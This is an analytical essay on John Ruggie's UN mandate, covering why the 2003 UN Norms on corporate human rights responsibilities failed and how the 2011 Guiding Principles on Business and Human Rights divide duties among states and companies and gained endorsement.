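# John Ruggie's UN mandate and the making of the 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights

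## Why the 2003 UN Norms failed and Ruggie was appointed

The 31 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights set out what governments and companies should do to prevent and remedy the harm that businesses do to people's rights. John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, wrote them during his six years as Special Representative of the UN Secretary-General, an independent expert post, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. They create no new legal obligations. Ruggie was appointed because a more ambitious text, the draft Norms of 2003, had failed. The Norms would have placed human rights duties directly on companies. In *UN Guiding Principles*, his short account of the mandate, he attributes its creation to governments' disagreement over that draft.

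Human rights treaties bind states. A government that joins one agrees to respect the rights it lists and to stop others, including companies, from violating them. A company's duties then come from the national laws that the government writes and enforces. This depends on the government being willing and able to do both, and the worst cases tend to arise where it is not. For his first report to the UN, the *Interim report of the Special Representative of the Secretary-General* (2006), Ruggie examined 65 cases of alleged corporate abuse that campaign groups had recently reported. Two thirds concerned oil, gas and mining. The cases came from 27 countries. Nearly two thirds of these countries were in conflict or had just emerged from it, and 25 scored below the world average on a World Bank index of the rule of law. Ruggie cautioned that campaigners probably pick egregious cases, so the sample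 shows only what the worst situations look like.

Corporate structure adds to the difficulty. Ruggie put the number of transnational firms at about 70,000, with some 700,000 subsidiaries and millions of suppliers. In its *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner on Human Rights* (2005), the UN's human rights office, OHCHR, described the concern that a company with headquarters in one country, operations in a second and assets in a third might escape the jurisdiction of all three.

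The UN spent much of the 1970s and 1980s on a code of conduct for transnational companies but never finished it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, issued guidelines for multinational enterprises in 1976, and the International Labour Organization followed with a declaration in 1977. In 1999 Secretary-General Kofi Annan proposed the Global Compact, whose members volunteer to support a short list of principles. Weissbrodt and Kruger (2003), in an article with the same title as the Norms, *Norms on the Responsibilities of Transnational Corporations and Other Business Enterprises*, complained that none of these earlier efforts bound all businesses to a minimum standard.

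Lawyers call such instruments soft law, meaning standards that carry official authority but are not legally binding. Unlike a treaty, which is hard law and creates obligations from the outset, soft law starts as a recommendation. Over the years it may shape how courts read treaties, help to establish custom, or serve as the first draft of a treaty. Weissbrodt and Kruger explained that soft law carries more authority the higher the rank of the UN body that adopts it and the closer the vote comes to consensus. Rank mattered a good deal for the Norms because they came from the Sub-Commission on the Promotion and Protection of Human Rights, a body of independent experts who could write a text but needed governments to give it political weight. The Sub-Commission advised the Commission on Human Rights, where 53 governments sat and voted until the Human Rights Council replaced it in 2006. The Commission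 answered to the UN's Economic and Social Council, also a body of governments.

### What the Norms required

In 1998 the Sub-Commission set up a working group of five of its members to study transnational companies, and a year later the group asked David Weissbrodt, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, to draft a code. The draft was revised several times, and seminars were held for campaign groups, unions, companies and scholars. On 13 August 2003 the Sub-Commission approved the final version as the *Norms on the Responsibilities of Transnational Corporations and Other Business Enterprises* (2003). Its 23 articles were written in the language of a treaty.

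Article 1 of the Norms gives states the primary responsibility to "promote, secure the fulfilment of, respect, ensure respect of and ..." human rights. It uses the same five verbs for the obligations of companies within their "spheres of activity and influence". A company can respect a right simply by not violating it. But protecting a right means stopping others from violating it, and securing its fulfilment can mean paying for clinics or schools, which is ordinarily a government's job.

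The Norms barred companies from engaging in or benefiting from war crimes, torture or forced labour (article 3). Companies had to pay wages that gave workers and their families an adequate standard of living (article 8) and help realise the rights to food, water, health, housing and education (article 12). The definitions covered businesses of any size, although the working group wanted the Norms to have little effect on corner bakeries and dry cleaners. Companies had to include the Norms in their contracts with suppliers, and under an official commentary they were to stop doing business with partners that refused to reform.

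Two articles dealt with enforcement. Under article 16, UN bodies and other international and national mechanisms, "already in existence or yet to be created", would periodically monitor companies, drawing on complaints and on evidence from campaign groups. Article 18 required companies to give "prompt, effective and adequate reparation" to people harmed by a failure to comply, and directed national courts and international tribunals to apply the Norms when setting damages. Without waiting for governments, the Sub-Commission used the resolution that approved the Norms to ask its working group to collect information on how businesses were behaving, invite the companies concerned to respond, and send out recommendations.

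### How governments responded

Kinley and Chambers, in *The UN Human Rights Norms for Corporations*, observe that most states and companies noticed the Norms only in August 2003, after which the debate became intense and at times intemperate. Campaign groups strongly supported the Norms. In 2004, 194 civil society organisations signed Amnesty International's written statement to the Commission, *Report of the Sub-Commission on the Promotion and Protection of Human Rights*.

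The main business federations were just as strongly against the Norms. The International Organisation of Employers and the International Chamber of Commerce argued in their *Joint views of the IOE and ICC* (2004) that the Norms would undermine both human rights and business. According to CETIM, a Geneva campaign group hostile to their position, the two federations set out their case in some 40 pages and maintained that only states have human rights obligations. Business was divided, though. Geoffrey Chandler, a former director of Shell International who had founded Amnesty's business group in Britain, called the paper "a farrago of mis-statements" in his *Response to the Joint Views of the International Chamber of Commerce* (2004). Meanwhile, a group of companies that included Barclays, Hewlett-Packard and Statoil was testing the Norms in practice.

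When OHCHR consulted governments and interested groups in 2004, employers' groups, many states and some companies criticized the Norms, while campaign groups, some states and some companies supported them. Critics said the Norms misstated international law and bound companies to treaties that the countries where they operated might not have ratified. They also argued that the Norms left companies to balance competing public interests, which elected governments are better placed to do, and gave states an excuse to neglect their own duties. Supporters replied that voluntary codes work only for well-intentioned companies. They wanted a common standard for competing firms, a remedy for victims, and rules that would apply even where the state was unwilling or unable to act.

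By then the Commission had already dealt with the draft, adopting decision 2004/116 without a vote on 20 April 2004. According to Amnesty International, Britain had proposed the decision on behalf of twelve other states. In the text, which appears in the *Draft report of the Commission* (2004), the Commission thanked the Sub-Commission for its work and said the Norms contained "useful elements and ideas". It also said that it had not requested the document, that as a draft proposal the document had "no legal standing", and that the Sub-Commission should not monitor anyone under it. The Economic and Social Council repeated all three points that July in *Responsibilities of transnational corporations and related business enterprises* (2004). Neither body said whether the Norms were right about the law, a question the business federations had already raised in their paper of March 2004.

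OHCHR reported in February 2005 that opinion was still divided and recommended keeping the Norms under consideration. The Commission chose to start again with a person instead of a text. Its resolution 2005/69 of 20 April 2005, *Human rights and transnational corporations and other business enterprises*, asked the Secretary-General to appoint a special representative for two years and set five tasks:

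- to identify and clarify standards of corporate responsibility and accountability for human rights;
- to elaborate on the role of states in regulating companies and judging their conduct;
- to clarify what concepts such as "complicity" and "sphere of influence" mean for companies;
- to develop methods for assessing the effect of business activities on human rights;
- to compile a compendium of best practices of states and companies.

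The resolution does not mention the Norms. It passed by 49 votes to 3, with Australia, South Africa and the United States against and Burkina Faso abstaining, according to the roll call in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Commission requests Secretary-General to appoint special representative on transnational corporations*. The opponents held different positions. Amnesty International's *2005 UN Commission on Human Rights* (2005) reports that the United States was worried about any development of standards for business, while South Africa had tried and failed to add an explicit reference to the Norms. Amnesty welcomed the new post and expected its holder to build on the Norms.

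Annan announced Ruggie's appointment on 28 July 2005. Ruggie, a scholar of international affairs at Harvard's Kennedy School, had been Assistant Secretary-General for strategic planning from 1997 to 2001. According to *Annan appoints Ruggie special representative on rights, corporations, businesses* (UN News, 2005), he had helped Annan launch the Global Compact and win adoption of the Millennium Development Goals.

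### Ruggie's case against the Norms

Seven months later Ruggie rejected the Norms as a basis for his work. In his interim report, he credited them with collecting in one place the rights that business can affect and the documents that define those rights. He thought that if the drafters had stopped at such an inventory, with benchmarks for good and bad practice, the debate might have been about what belonged in it. Instead, he wrote, the exercise "became engulfed by its own doctrinal excesses".

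Ruggie first criticized the Norms' claim to legal authority. The drafters presented them both as a restatement of international legal principles that already applied to business and as the first international initiative of the kind that was not voluntary, and so in some sense binding on companies. Ruggie argued that, taken literally, these claims could not both be true. Apart perhaps from certain war crimes and crimes against humanity, no generally accepted principle of international law bound companies directly, so the Norms could bind them only if they contained new law. In his view, the drafters had taken instruments written for states and "simply" asserted that many of their provisions now applied to companies.

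Ruggie drew part of his evidence from American courts. The Alien Tort Claims Act of 1789 lets foreigners sue in the United States over wrongs that violate international law, and it had produced much of the case law on companies. The Supreme Court had told lower courts to recognise only international norms that were specific, obligatory and universal. Ruggie counted 36 cases against companies. Courts had dismissed 20, the parties had settled 3, 13 were still pending, and plaintiffs had won none. These figures are limited evidence, because they come from one unusual statute and a court can dismiss a case for reasons unrelated to whether international law binds companies. But if the whole range of human rights already bound business, one would expect some sign of it in these cases, and Ruggie found movement only in a narrow area of international criminal law.

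The other half of Ruggie's critique concerned how the Norms divided responsibilities between states and companies. He called companies "specialized organs" of society, whose particular functions should give them particular responsibilities, but the Norms contained no principle for determining these. Some provisions would even have held companies to higher standards than states, because they relied on instruments that some states had not ratified. The only limit on a company's duties was its "sphere of influence", which nobody had defined. Ruggie predicted that in practice duties would fall to whoever could carry them out, so that where a government failed to provide water or policing, the nearest large company would have to do so. Governments and companies would then try to push duties onto each other, and citizens would find it harder to hold their own government accountable, since companies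 are not democratic institutions.

### How well the critique holds up

Weissbrodt and Kruger did make both claims that Ruggie found incompatible, but their article partly answers his objection. They called the Norms nonvoluntary because the Norms came with implementation procedures and a channel for complaints. They also stated that the Norms were not a treaty, had started as soft law, and had "room to become more binding in the future". On that reading, much of the contradiction disappears, since a document can restate binding law, and even provide for monitoring, without being binding itself.

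The Norms could only restate law that already existed, and their defence is weak on this point. Weissbrodt and Kruger acknowledged that there did not yet appear to be an international consensus on the place of businesses in the legal order, and wrote that the Norms included best practices alongside legal principles. A duty to pay a living wage or to help realise the right to housing may be a good idea, but in 2003 international law placed no such duty on companies. Ruggie's objection therefore holds as a complaint that the Norms overclaimed. This probably did more damage than a logical contradiction would have, because it made the Norms easy for the business federations to attack.

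Ruggie and FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, disagreed about how the Norms divided duties between states and companies, and it is harder to say who was right. FIDH's *Position paper* on the interim report called the Norms "a promising step" and urged Ruggie to build on them. It argued that he had misread the Norms, and that they left states with the primary responsibility and did not make companies "co-equal duty bearers". FIDH was right about the wording. Article 1 opens with the responsibility of states, and under article 19 nothing in the Norms reduces it.

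Ruggie conceded in his *Comment on FIDH Position Paper* that this might well be what the drafters had intended, but he objected to what would follow once anyone applied the text. He borrowed an example from the human rights lawyer Philip Alston, who had asked whether Shell's sphere of influence in the Niger Delta did not cover everything from the right to health to free speech and due process. If it did, the limit in article 1 would exclude very little. Ruggie told FIDH that building his mandate on the Norms would mean building on "the analytical equivalent of quicksand".

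Calling the state's responsibility primary establishes who should act first, but not what a company must do once the state has failed, which is the situation the Norms were meant for. Weissbrodt and Kruger insisted that no company could be asked to replace a government, yet they also considered it a strength of the Norms that businesses with more power and influence would carry more responsibility. It is difficult to see how both positions could hold in a district where an oil company is the only functioning institution. So Ruggie's point about the missing principle stands. His forecast that states and companies would game the system is plausible but can't be tested, because the Norms never took effect.

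Ruggie was less convincing when he added that neither governments nor business had shown any interest in basing his mandate on the Norms. South Africa had proposed an amendment naming the Norms, and OHCHR had found supporters of them among both states and companies, though too few to win over the Commission.

Ruggie accepted that international law could bind companies. The interim report acknowledges "legitimate arguments" for direct obligations, above all where the host government cannot or will not enforce its own. He saw no conceptual barrier to states imposing them, whether by extending national law to their own firms' foreign operations or by creating some form of international jurisdiction. He objected that the drafters had presented as existing law obligations that only states could create. This did not resolve the main concern of the Norms' supporters, since Ruggie's own survey had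 found the worst allegations in the kind of country where a duty that depends on the host government protects people least. He still declined to make a binding instrument his goal. He told FIDH that his job was to find whatever measures worked best in people's daily lives, an approach he called principled pragmatism. He also still had to supply the principle for dividing duties that he had found missing from the Norms.

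## How the framework divides responsibility between states and companies

In *Protect, Respect and Remedy*, Ruggie (2008) divided responsibility into three parts, which he called pillars. States have a legal duty to protect people from abuse by companies. Companies have a separate responsibility to respect human rights, whatever the state does. People whose rights a company has harmed need better access to remedy, which both states and companies should help provide. In 2011 he turned this framework into 31 principles with commentary.

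Ruggie based the division on his argument that globalization had opened "governance gaps" between the reach of companies and the capacity of societies to manage the harm companies do. Company law contributes to these gaps. A parent company is generally not liable for wrongs its subsidiary commits, even when it owns all the shares, because the law treats the two as separate entities. A company is even further removed from wrongs committed by an outside supplier.

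Investment law adds to the problem. More than 2,500 bilateral investment treaties allowed foreign investors to take governments to binding arbitration, sometimes over social or environmental laws that applied equally to local firms. European mining investors had challenged South Africa's black economic empowerment laws in this way. Some investors also negotiate stabilization clauses, which exempt a project from new laws or compensate the investor for complying with them. Ruggie's next report to the UN Human Rights Council, *Business and human rights* (2009), covers a study of nearly 90 investment contracts. Seven of the 11 from sub-Saharan Africa had clauses covering every new law for the life of the project, while no contract with an OECD country exempted the investor from new laws.

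A government that wants to regulate a mine may lack inspectors, fear losing the investment, or face a claim for compensation. The investor's home government may also hesitate because it is unsure how far it can legally regulate abroad and worries that firms will move their headquarters. Ruggie concluded that competition limits what any state or company will do alone, and that harm can result even when nobody intends it.

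### The state duty to protect

Principles 1 to 10 cover the state duty to protect, whose core is existing law. Under principle 1, states must take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuse by companies within their territory or jurisdiction. This is a standard of conduct, so a state breaches it by failing to take those steps, not merely because a company abuses someone. *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (Ruggie, 2011) uses "must" in only two of its 31 principles, principle 1 and principle 25 on remedy, and "should" in most of the rest.

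The other principles on states are largely about policy. States should enforce existing laws and check that company law does not keep firms from respecting human rights (principle 3). They should take extra steps with firms they own or support (4), oversee private providers of public services (5), and use their purchasing power to promote respect for human rights (6). Principle 7 deals with conflict zones. The last three concern consistency between government departments (8), in investment treaties and contracts (9), and in international institutions (10). Ruggie had found that trade and investment ministries often worked without knowing their own government's human rights obligations. Few export credit agencies, which insure or finance risky business abroad, explicitly considered human rights.

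The state duty to protect human rights is weakest in the most worrying cases, when companies operate abroad in countries that can't control them. According to the commentary on principle 2, international law does not generally require or forbid states to regulate their companies' conduct abroad. Home states "should" make clear that they expect companies to respect human rights everywhere. If the host state can't control a mining company and the home state chooses not to, the state duty offers limited protection, and much depends on the company's own responsibilities.

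### One responsibility, all rights

Ruggie objected that the Norms gave companies nearly the full range of state duties for a limited list of rights, which led to long arguments about what belonged on the list. He instead gave companies one specific responsibility, to respect rights, and applied it to every internationally recognised right. At a minimum, these are the rights in the International Bill of Human Rights (the Universal Declaration of 1948 and the two covenants that turned it into treaty law) and the principles behind the International Labour Organization's core conventions.

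Respecting rights means avoiding infringing them and addressing any harm the company is involved in. All companies have this responsibility, though a small firm may need simpler procedures than a large one. They can't offset harm in one place with good works in another. The responsibility also doesn't depend on the state's performance, so neither side gains by pushing duties onto the other, which Ruggie had feared would happen under the Norms.

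The case for covering all rights drew on *Corporations and human rights* (2008), a UN Human Rights Council study that OHCHR carried out for Ruggie. The researchers started with nearly 400 allegations on which the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre had sought a company's response. They removed duplicates and complaints that alleged no actual abuse, such as objections to lobbying. This left 320 cases from February 2005 to December 2007, involving more than 250 firms. They then coded each case by the rights affected.

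The allegations covered every sector and region, and involved both labour rights and other rights. The right to health came up in nearly 75 per cent of cases, and the right to a safe workplace in 31 per cent. Workers and local communities were each the main group affected in 45 per cent of cases. In 41 per cent of cases, the company was allegedly involved indirectly, through abuses by suppliers (18 per cent) or by others, including governments (23 per cent).

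These percentages do not measure how often companies abuse rights. Nobody checked whether the allegations were true, and the sample probably undercounts labour disputes because the Resource Centre did not usually seek a response when a case was already before a court. The coding was also so generous that, given enough cases, it would find an effect on most rights. Where a report named no right, the researchers chose the rights that fitted its description. In one case about South African mines, they recorded an effect on the right to work because people who had contracted HIV could no longer hold a job.

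However, Ruggie didn't need a reliable count to show that a short list of rights would be incomplete. He needed only plausible examples involving rights that such a list might omit, and the study supplied many. Two fifths of the complaints also concerned companies' indirect involvement, which a responsibility limited to a company's own acts would not have covered.

### Why influence was the wrong test

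Ruggie still had to define how far companies' responsibility extended. The Norms had relied on the "sphere of influence", a concept from the Global Compact, which pictured it as concentric circles with employees at the centre and suppliers, the market, the community and governments further out. In a companion report, *Clarifying the Concepts of “Sphere of influence” and “Complicity”* (2008), Ruggie argued that "influence" conflates impact with leverage. Impact is the harm that a company's activities or relationships cause, while leverage is its ability to change the conduct of someone else who is causing harm.

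If leverage created responsibility, a company would have to help whenever it could, or in Ruggie's phrase, "can implies ought". It would be responsible for abuses it had no connection to, simply because the abuser might listen to it. Ruggie did not want companies to press governments whenever they had the power to. The circles were also misleading about distance, since an internet provider can violate the privacy of users on the other side of the world.

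Ruggie considered replacing influence with control or causation but found both too narrow. A company does not legally control most of its suppliers, and it can contribute to an abuse without directly causing it. He instead based responsibility on the actual or potential harm that results from a company's activities and the relationships connected to them. In *The Ruggie Framework* (2011), Mark Taylor of the Norwegian research institute Fafo gives the example of a large retailer that forces down its suppliers' prices, which affects workers throughout the supply chain. He points out that the retailer's responsibility arises from setting the price, not from its economic power.

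Ordinary morality requires somewhat more than this. Most people think that a bystander who can save a life with little sacrifice ought to do so, even if he had no part in creating the danger. Ruggie accepted that power and capacity may create moral obligations, and that emergencies can justify temporary help from whoever is able to give it, but he objected to assigning duties by capacity as a general rule. Ruggie (2010), in *Business and human rights*, repeated his warning that companies would end up doing the work of government, and added that the state would lose its reason to build up its own services. That is a good argument against a general duty to fulfil rights, but it is less persuasive against a narrow duty of rescue, because a company with only that duty would not be taking over the work of government.

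### Cause, contribution and direct links

Principles 11 to 24 set out procedures for companies to meet their responsibility to respect human rights. What a company should do depends on how it is involved in a harm. Principles 13, 19 and 22 distinguish three situations, shown here with invented examples.

| Involvement | Example | Action | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company causes the harm | It refuses to hire women | Stop or prevent the harm | Provide it or cooperate in providing it |
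| The company contributes to the harm | It lends trucks to police who use them in violent evictions | Stop contributing, and use leverage to reduce the remaining harm as far as possible | Provide it or cooperate in providing it |
| A business relationship links the harm directly to its operations, products or services | A supplier, without any pressure from the company, uses child labour to make its goods | Use leverage, try to gain more, and consider ending the relationship if that fails | Not required, though it may take part |

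Leverage therefore affects what a company can be expected to do, but only after the company's involvement has established that it has a responsibility. A buyer with little leverage over a supplier might try to gain more by offering training or working with other buyers. If nothing works, it should consider leaving, after assessing whether its departure would itself harm people. Leaving is harder when the supplier provides something essential that the company cannot reasonably get elsewhere. A company that stays should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm, and should accept the consequences for its reputation, finances or legal position. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change.

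Whether a company contributes to a harm or is only directly linked to it decides whether the company owes remedy, yet the principles contain no precise test for telling the two apart. In Taylor's retailer example, there is some point at which pushing down prices turns a link to underpaid workers into a contribution to their underpayment, but the principles do not define that point.

### Human rights due diligence

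A company can't avoid harm it does not know about. Ruggie found that most companies that claimed to respect human rights had no system for checking whether they did. He proposed human rights due diligence. Businesses already used "due diligence" to mean the checks they make before buying another firm. *Ten Years After* (2021), an article Ruggie co-wrote, describes two main differences: human rights due diligence continues throughout the life of the business, and it centres on people at risk, even where the company does not yet stand to lose money.

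Under the 2011 text the process has four steps:

- The company assesses actual and potential harm, drawing on human rights expertise and consulting the people who may be affected (principle 18). It repeats this before major decisions and as conditions change.
- It acts on the findings, which means giving someone responsibility for the problem, along with a budget and the authority to deal with it (19).
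- It tracks whether its response is working, using indicators and feedback from those affected (20).
- It communicates what it has done, with formal reports where the risk of severe harm is high (21).

The 2008 version had also named four elements: a human rights policy, impact assessment, integration into the company's management, and tracking. In 2011 Ruggie moved the policy out of due diligence and made it the foundation for everything else. Principle 16 calls for a public commitment approved at the company's most senior level. He also expanded integration to include action and made communication a separate step. This made the process more demanding because a company could no longer count adopting a policy as part of its due diligence and had to be ready to account to outsiders for the results.

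Some company lawyers worried that written assessments would give plaintiffs evidence. Ruggie replied in his 2009 report to the UN Human Rights Council that the legal danger lay in learning of a risk and ignoring it, or in misrepresenting the findings. Under the commentary on principle 17, due diligence may help a company show that it took every reasonable step, but does not by itself free the company from liability.

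A company that can't deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe, or with those that delay would make impossible to remedy (principle 24). Under the commentary on principle 14, severity depends on the harm's "scale, scope and irremediable character", not on the cost to the company. These terms most naturally mean how grave the harm is, how many people it affects, and whether anyone can put it right afterwards.

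### Access to remedy

Principles 25 to 31 deal with what happens when prevention fails. States must provide access to effective remedy, primarily through the courts. Under principle 26, they should consider how to remove barriers such as high costs, the lack of class actions, and rules that let corporate groups avoid liability by dividing it among their members. Principle 27 says states should also offer alternatives to the courts. Ruggie's research for the 2008 report had found 85 recognised national human rights institutions, of which at least 40 could handle some complaints about companies. The OECD's National Contact Points, government offices that hear complaints under its guidelines for multinationals, had too often failed to provide remedy, and some were housed in ministries whose job was to promote business.

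Companies should set up or take part in grievance mechanisms that workers and communities can use directly (29). These may catch a dispute early, but should not block access to courts or undermine trade unions. Principle 31 has eight criteria. Any mechanism outside the courts should be:

- legitimate, so that the people it is meant for trust it;
- accessible, including to people who face barriers of language, cost or fear of reprisal;
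- predictable, with a known procedure and an indicative timetable;
- equitable, so that complainants can get the information and advice they need;
- transparent about the progress of complaints and its own performance;
- compatible with human rights in its outcomes;
- a source of learning that helps to prevent further harm.

A company's own grievance mechanism should also be based on dialogue with the people who use it. Ruggie added this because a company can't legitimately be the subject of a complaint and also decide its outcome. If the two sides need a ruling, an independent third party should make it.

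### A worked example: the guarded mine

In a hypothetical case, a foreign company runs a gold mine, and state police guard it at the company's request, using the company's vehicles. A dozen villagers cross the site to reach their fields, and the police have begun firing at them. The company directly employs the mine's 400 workers and pays them less than the national minimum wage.

The Norms would have required the company to protect the villagers as well as respect their rights, because the mine lay within its sphere of activity and influence. The company would have had to pay wages that gave workers and their families an adequate standard of living, compensate people it had harmed, and help realise rights such as health, housing and education. The Norms did not rank these duties or define where the company's responsibility ended and the government's began.

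The Guiding Principles separate the duties of states from the responsibilities of companies. Police are agents of the state, so if they unlawfully shot villagers, the state would breach its existing obligation to respect the right to life. The state should control its police and investigate their conduct. It should also enforce the minimum wage (principles 1 and 3) and give villagers and workers access to remedy (25 and 26). If a company's home state has insured its project, that state should take additional steps to protect against abuses by the company, including requiring human rights due diligence where appropriate (4).

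The company causes the underpayment, so it should raise wages and pay the workers what it owes them. It most likely contributes to the shootings, because it asked for the police and lends them vehicles. It should consult the villagers, stop lending vehicles for operations that put them at risk, and use its leverage with the police commander and the ministry to change how the police use force. It might also open a safe path to the fields. Since the shootings could amount to gross abuses, it should treat the risk as a matter of legal compliance (23). If someone has already been hurt, it should help provide remedy. If the government had posted the police without being asked and the company had given them no help, the company would probably only be directly linked to the shootings. It would still have to use its leverage, but would not have to provide remedy itself.

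If the company must choose, the villagers come first. Far more workers are affected, but back pay can largely make up for lost wages, while nothing can reverse a death. Principle 24 applies only when a company can't address both problems at once. Here the payroll office can correct wages while senior managers deal with the police, so the company shouldn't delay the wages.

The two approaches would require similar responses to the shootings but differ more on other needs. If the village had no clinic, the Norms could have required the company to help provide health care. Under the principles, the company would have no such responsibility unless its operations had damaged the villagers' health or it had taken on the task, for instance by contract.

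### The basis in social expectation

Ruggie based the company's responsibility in this example on what society expects of business, sometimes called a company's social licence to operate. He chose the word "responsibility" over "duty" because it does not come from international law. This seems a weak foundation, because expectations vary between places and change over time, whereas human rights are supposed to protect people even when those around them expect nothing. A company could also fail to meet everyone's expectations without breaking any law.

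Ruggie defended the corporate responsibility to respect human rights most fully in his 2009 report. He acknowledged that social norms vary by region and industry, but argued that this responsibility had gained near-universal recognition. Almost every voluntary company and industry code included it, as did the OECD and International Labour Organization instruments. The largest business federations had told him that companies should obey the law even where nobody enforces it, and follow international principles where national law is absent. He added that communities, campaign groups and the media routinely exposed violations. In 2010 he wrote that the responsibility was not a "law-free zone", since national law already required parts of it.

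This shows that the norm exists, but not that it is justified. Many companies had endorsed it without any system for following it, so their statements are weak evidence of commitment. Exposure also affects companies unevenly, because a consumer brand has more to fear from a campaign than a mining firm few people have heard of.

As a moral objection, though, the charge of weakness is easier to answer than Ruggie's reply suggests. The principles take the rights companies should respect from international human rights instruments, not from social expectation. Most moral theories would also support the central demand, to do no harm, without appealing to expectations. If Ruggie had said this more plainly, he would have had an answer for places where people expect little of business.

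The legal objection is stronger. *Ten Years After* acknowledges that soft law has no body to oversee or enforce it. If the mining company ignores the principles, the villagers can sue only where national law gives them a claim and a court will hear it. Ruggie's diagnosis began with places where neither is likely. But if he had declared the responsibility legally binding, he would have repeated the overclaim he had criticized in the Norms.

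## How Ruggie won endorsement without a treaty

The principles would not be legally binding, so they would matter only if governments, companies and campaign groups accepted them. But Ruggie had little to bargain with. His post was unpaid, had no independent authority and at first had no budget or staff. He later hired a team with voluntary contributions from governments (Ruggie 2014, *Global Governance and “New Governance Theory”*).

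Ruggie had named his method "principled pragmatism" in the last paragraph of his interim report of February 2006. He defined it as combining an "unflinching commitment" to strengthening human rights in relation to business with "a pragmatic attachment to what works best in creating change" in people's daily lives. A measure can "work" by reducing harm or by winning the agreement of the people who must carry it out. Ruggie needed both, since a rule could not protect anyone if nobody followed it. His critics later accused him of settling for agreement.

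### Evidence and legal research

Ruggie (2017) writes in *The Social Construction of the UN Guiding Principles* that anecdotes had dominated the earlier debate on all sides, so he set out to establish facts that everyone could start from. In an early attempt, he surveyed 65 alleged abuses. Oil, gas and mining companies dominated the sample and accounted for most of the gravest allegations, which were typically about security forces guarding company property. Food and drink companies came a distant second, with disputes over land, water and labour. The main problem in clothing was working conditions at suppliers, and in information technology it was privacy and free expression.

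Because the survey's cases came from campaigners' reports, it couldn't measure how common abuse was. It did show that the typical harm differed between industries, and Ruggie concluded that policy would have to allow for those differences.

He also surveyed the Fortune Global 500, the world's largest companies by revenue, asking whether they had human rights policies, which standards they cited, whether they assessed their impact on human rights, and what they thought they owed to different groups. The companies were describing themselves, so their answers were better evidence of what large firms would claim than of how they behaved. The International Organisation of Employers and the International Chamber of Commerce, which had led the opposition to the Norms, helped conduct the survey. Ruggie also asked the employers' organisation to work out how companies should handle dilemmas in badly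 governed countries. This gave the federations a stake in his project.

Ruggie also dropped one of the Commission's requests for pragmatic reasons. It had asked him to develop methods for assessing companies' impact on human rights. In his interim report, he said he lacked the time and resources to do this and would follow two existing projects instead. The Danish Institute for Human Rights was running one, and the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank that invests in private companies, was funding the other.

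Lawyers did free research for Ruggie. He began with Harvard Law School and volunteers in the United States, Britain and Australia, and more than two dozen law firms eventually contributed. In one project, firms examined company law in 39 jurisdictions and found that all had some form of limited liability and of legal separation between a company and its owners, including parent companies.

The Norms would have treated a corporate group as one enterprise for liability, but Ruggie saw no government preparing to abandon the legal separation between parent companies and their subsidiaries. He turned instead to risk management, because multinationals already add up their risks across the whole group and rarely invoke legal separation in doing so. Human rights due diligence could fit into that process. The work also brought human rights to the attention of companies' chief lawyers, and sometimes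 their chief executives, when it had often been left to the social responsibility department. But the decision left legal separation in place, though Ruggie had identified it as an obstacle to holding parent companies accountable.

### Consultations, visits and trials

Ruggie held his first formal meetings in Geneva, New York, London, Paris and Washington. By the end of his mandate he had convened 47 international consultations, on every continent, according to his final speech as Special Representative, *Presentation of Report to United Nations Human Rights Council* (2011). Most of the consultations brought together governments, companies and civil society.

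Ruggie and his team also made more than 20 visits to business operations and communities. In 2006 he said that companies invited him but did not pay for the visits, that he held separate discussions with community groups, and that he would not report on the companies or the countries. These terms probably made it easier for companies to let him in, but they also meant outsiders couldn't check what he had seen or how he interpreted it.

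He then asked companies to try out his proposals. Ten spent 18 months working out how to fit human rights into their risk management. Others tested grievance mechanisms with workers and communities in five countries, each in a different industry. In a spring 2011 interview with the *Fletcher Forum*, an international affairs journal, Ruggie said that due diligence had to "make sense inside of a company" or nobody would do it.

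A diverse group of states also held informal retreats where officials worked through conflict scenarios and looked for gaps in their own laws. Investment treaty negotiators helped shape the investment proposals, while human rights organisations and plaintiffs' lawyers suggested reforms to the courts. Ruggie thought that experience persuades people more reliably than even reasonable arguments do.

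The trials were useful evidence that willing companies could carry out the procedures. But feasible procedures may not reduce harm, and companies that volunteer for an 18-month trial are unlikely to resemble the worst offenders.

Ruggie released a draft of the principles in November 2010. Governments commented at an informal Council consultation and in writing, and individuals and institutions in more than 120 countries commented online. In January 2011, 125 organisations jointly objected that the draft was weaker in several respects than existing human rights standards. Ruggie made changes and released the final version in March. He told the *Fletcher Forum* that every group wanted something different and that their demands "mostly cancel each other out". This is a fair description of a negotiation, but it doesn't answer the 125 organisations' objection, because whether a text falls below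 existing standards doesn't depend on what business wanted from it.

### Why he avoided a treaty negotiation

In his 2014 account, Ruggie gives several reasons for not seeking a comprehensive treaty. The parties had no shared understanding of the problem, let alone of the solution. Business had fought the Norms, and the home and host countries of multinationals had different interests. A treaty covering the whole subject would also have conflicted with company, investment and trade law, which he believed no government was ready to subordinate to the full range of human rights. He still expected treaties to play a part eventually, and had written in 2007 that they should be "carefully crafted precision tools".

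He also kept the drafting out of intergovernmental negotiation. Governments could comment on any clause, but because Ruggie controlled the text, no delegation could stall it by refusing to agree to one. In place of negotiated consent, he relied on what he called "thick stakeholder consensus", a phrase he borrowed from the legal scholars Joost Pauwelyn, Ramses Wessel and Jan Wouters. They use it to mean broad agreement among the various people who will have to use the rules, and suggest that it can be superior to the "thin state consent" behind many treaties.

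The principles refer companies to the main human rights treaties for a list of the rights they should respect, but leave open whether those treaties bind companies. Ruggie believed that this careful wording allowed China and the United States to endorse a text that cites treaties they had not ratified.

### Adoption by other bodies

The UN had no means of enforcing the principles, and few direct links to companies. Soon after the Council approved his framework in 2008, Ruggie began working with organisations that had more influence over business. Three of them acted before the Council's final decision in June 2011:

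- The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a private body that sets industrial and management standards, adopted ISO 26000 in late 2010. This guidance on social responsibility has a human rights chapter that includes due diligence, and 94 per cent of ISO's national member bodies supported it.
- The IFC's board approved new sustainability standards for its clients in May 2011. They referred for the first time to the business responsibility to respect human rights. Another 72 financial institutions used the Equator Principles, a benchmark based on the IFC's standards.
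- Ministers from the 42 countries that followed the OECD's guidelines for multinationals updated them in the same month. They added a human rights chapter that took its text almost word for word from Ruggie's principles for companies.

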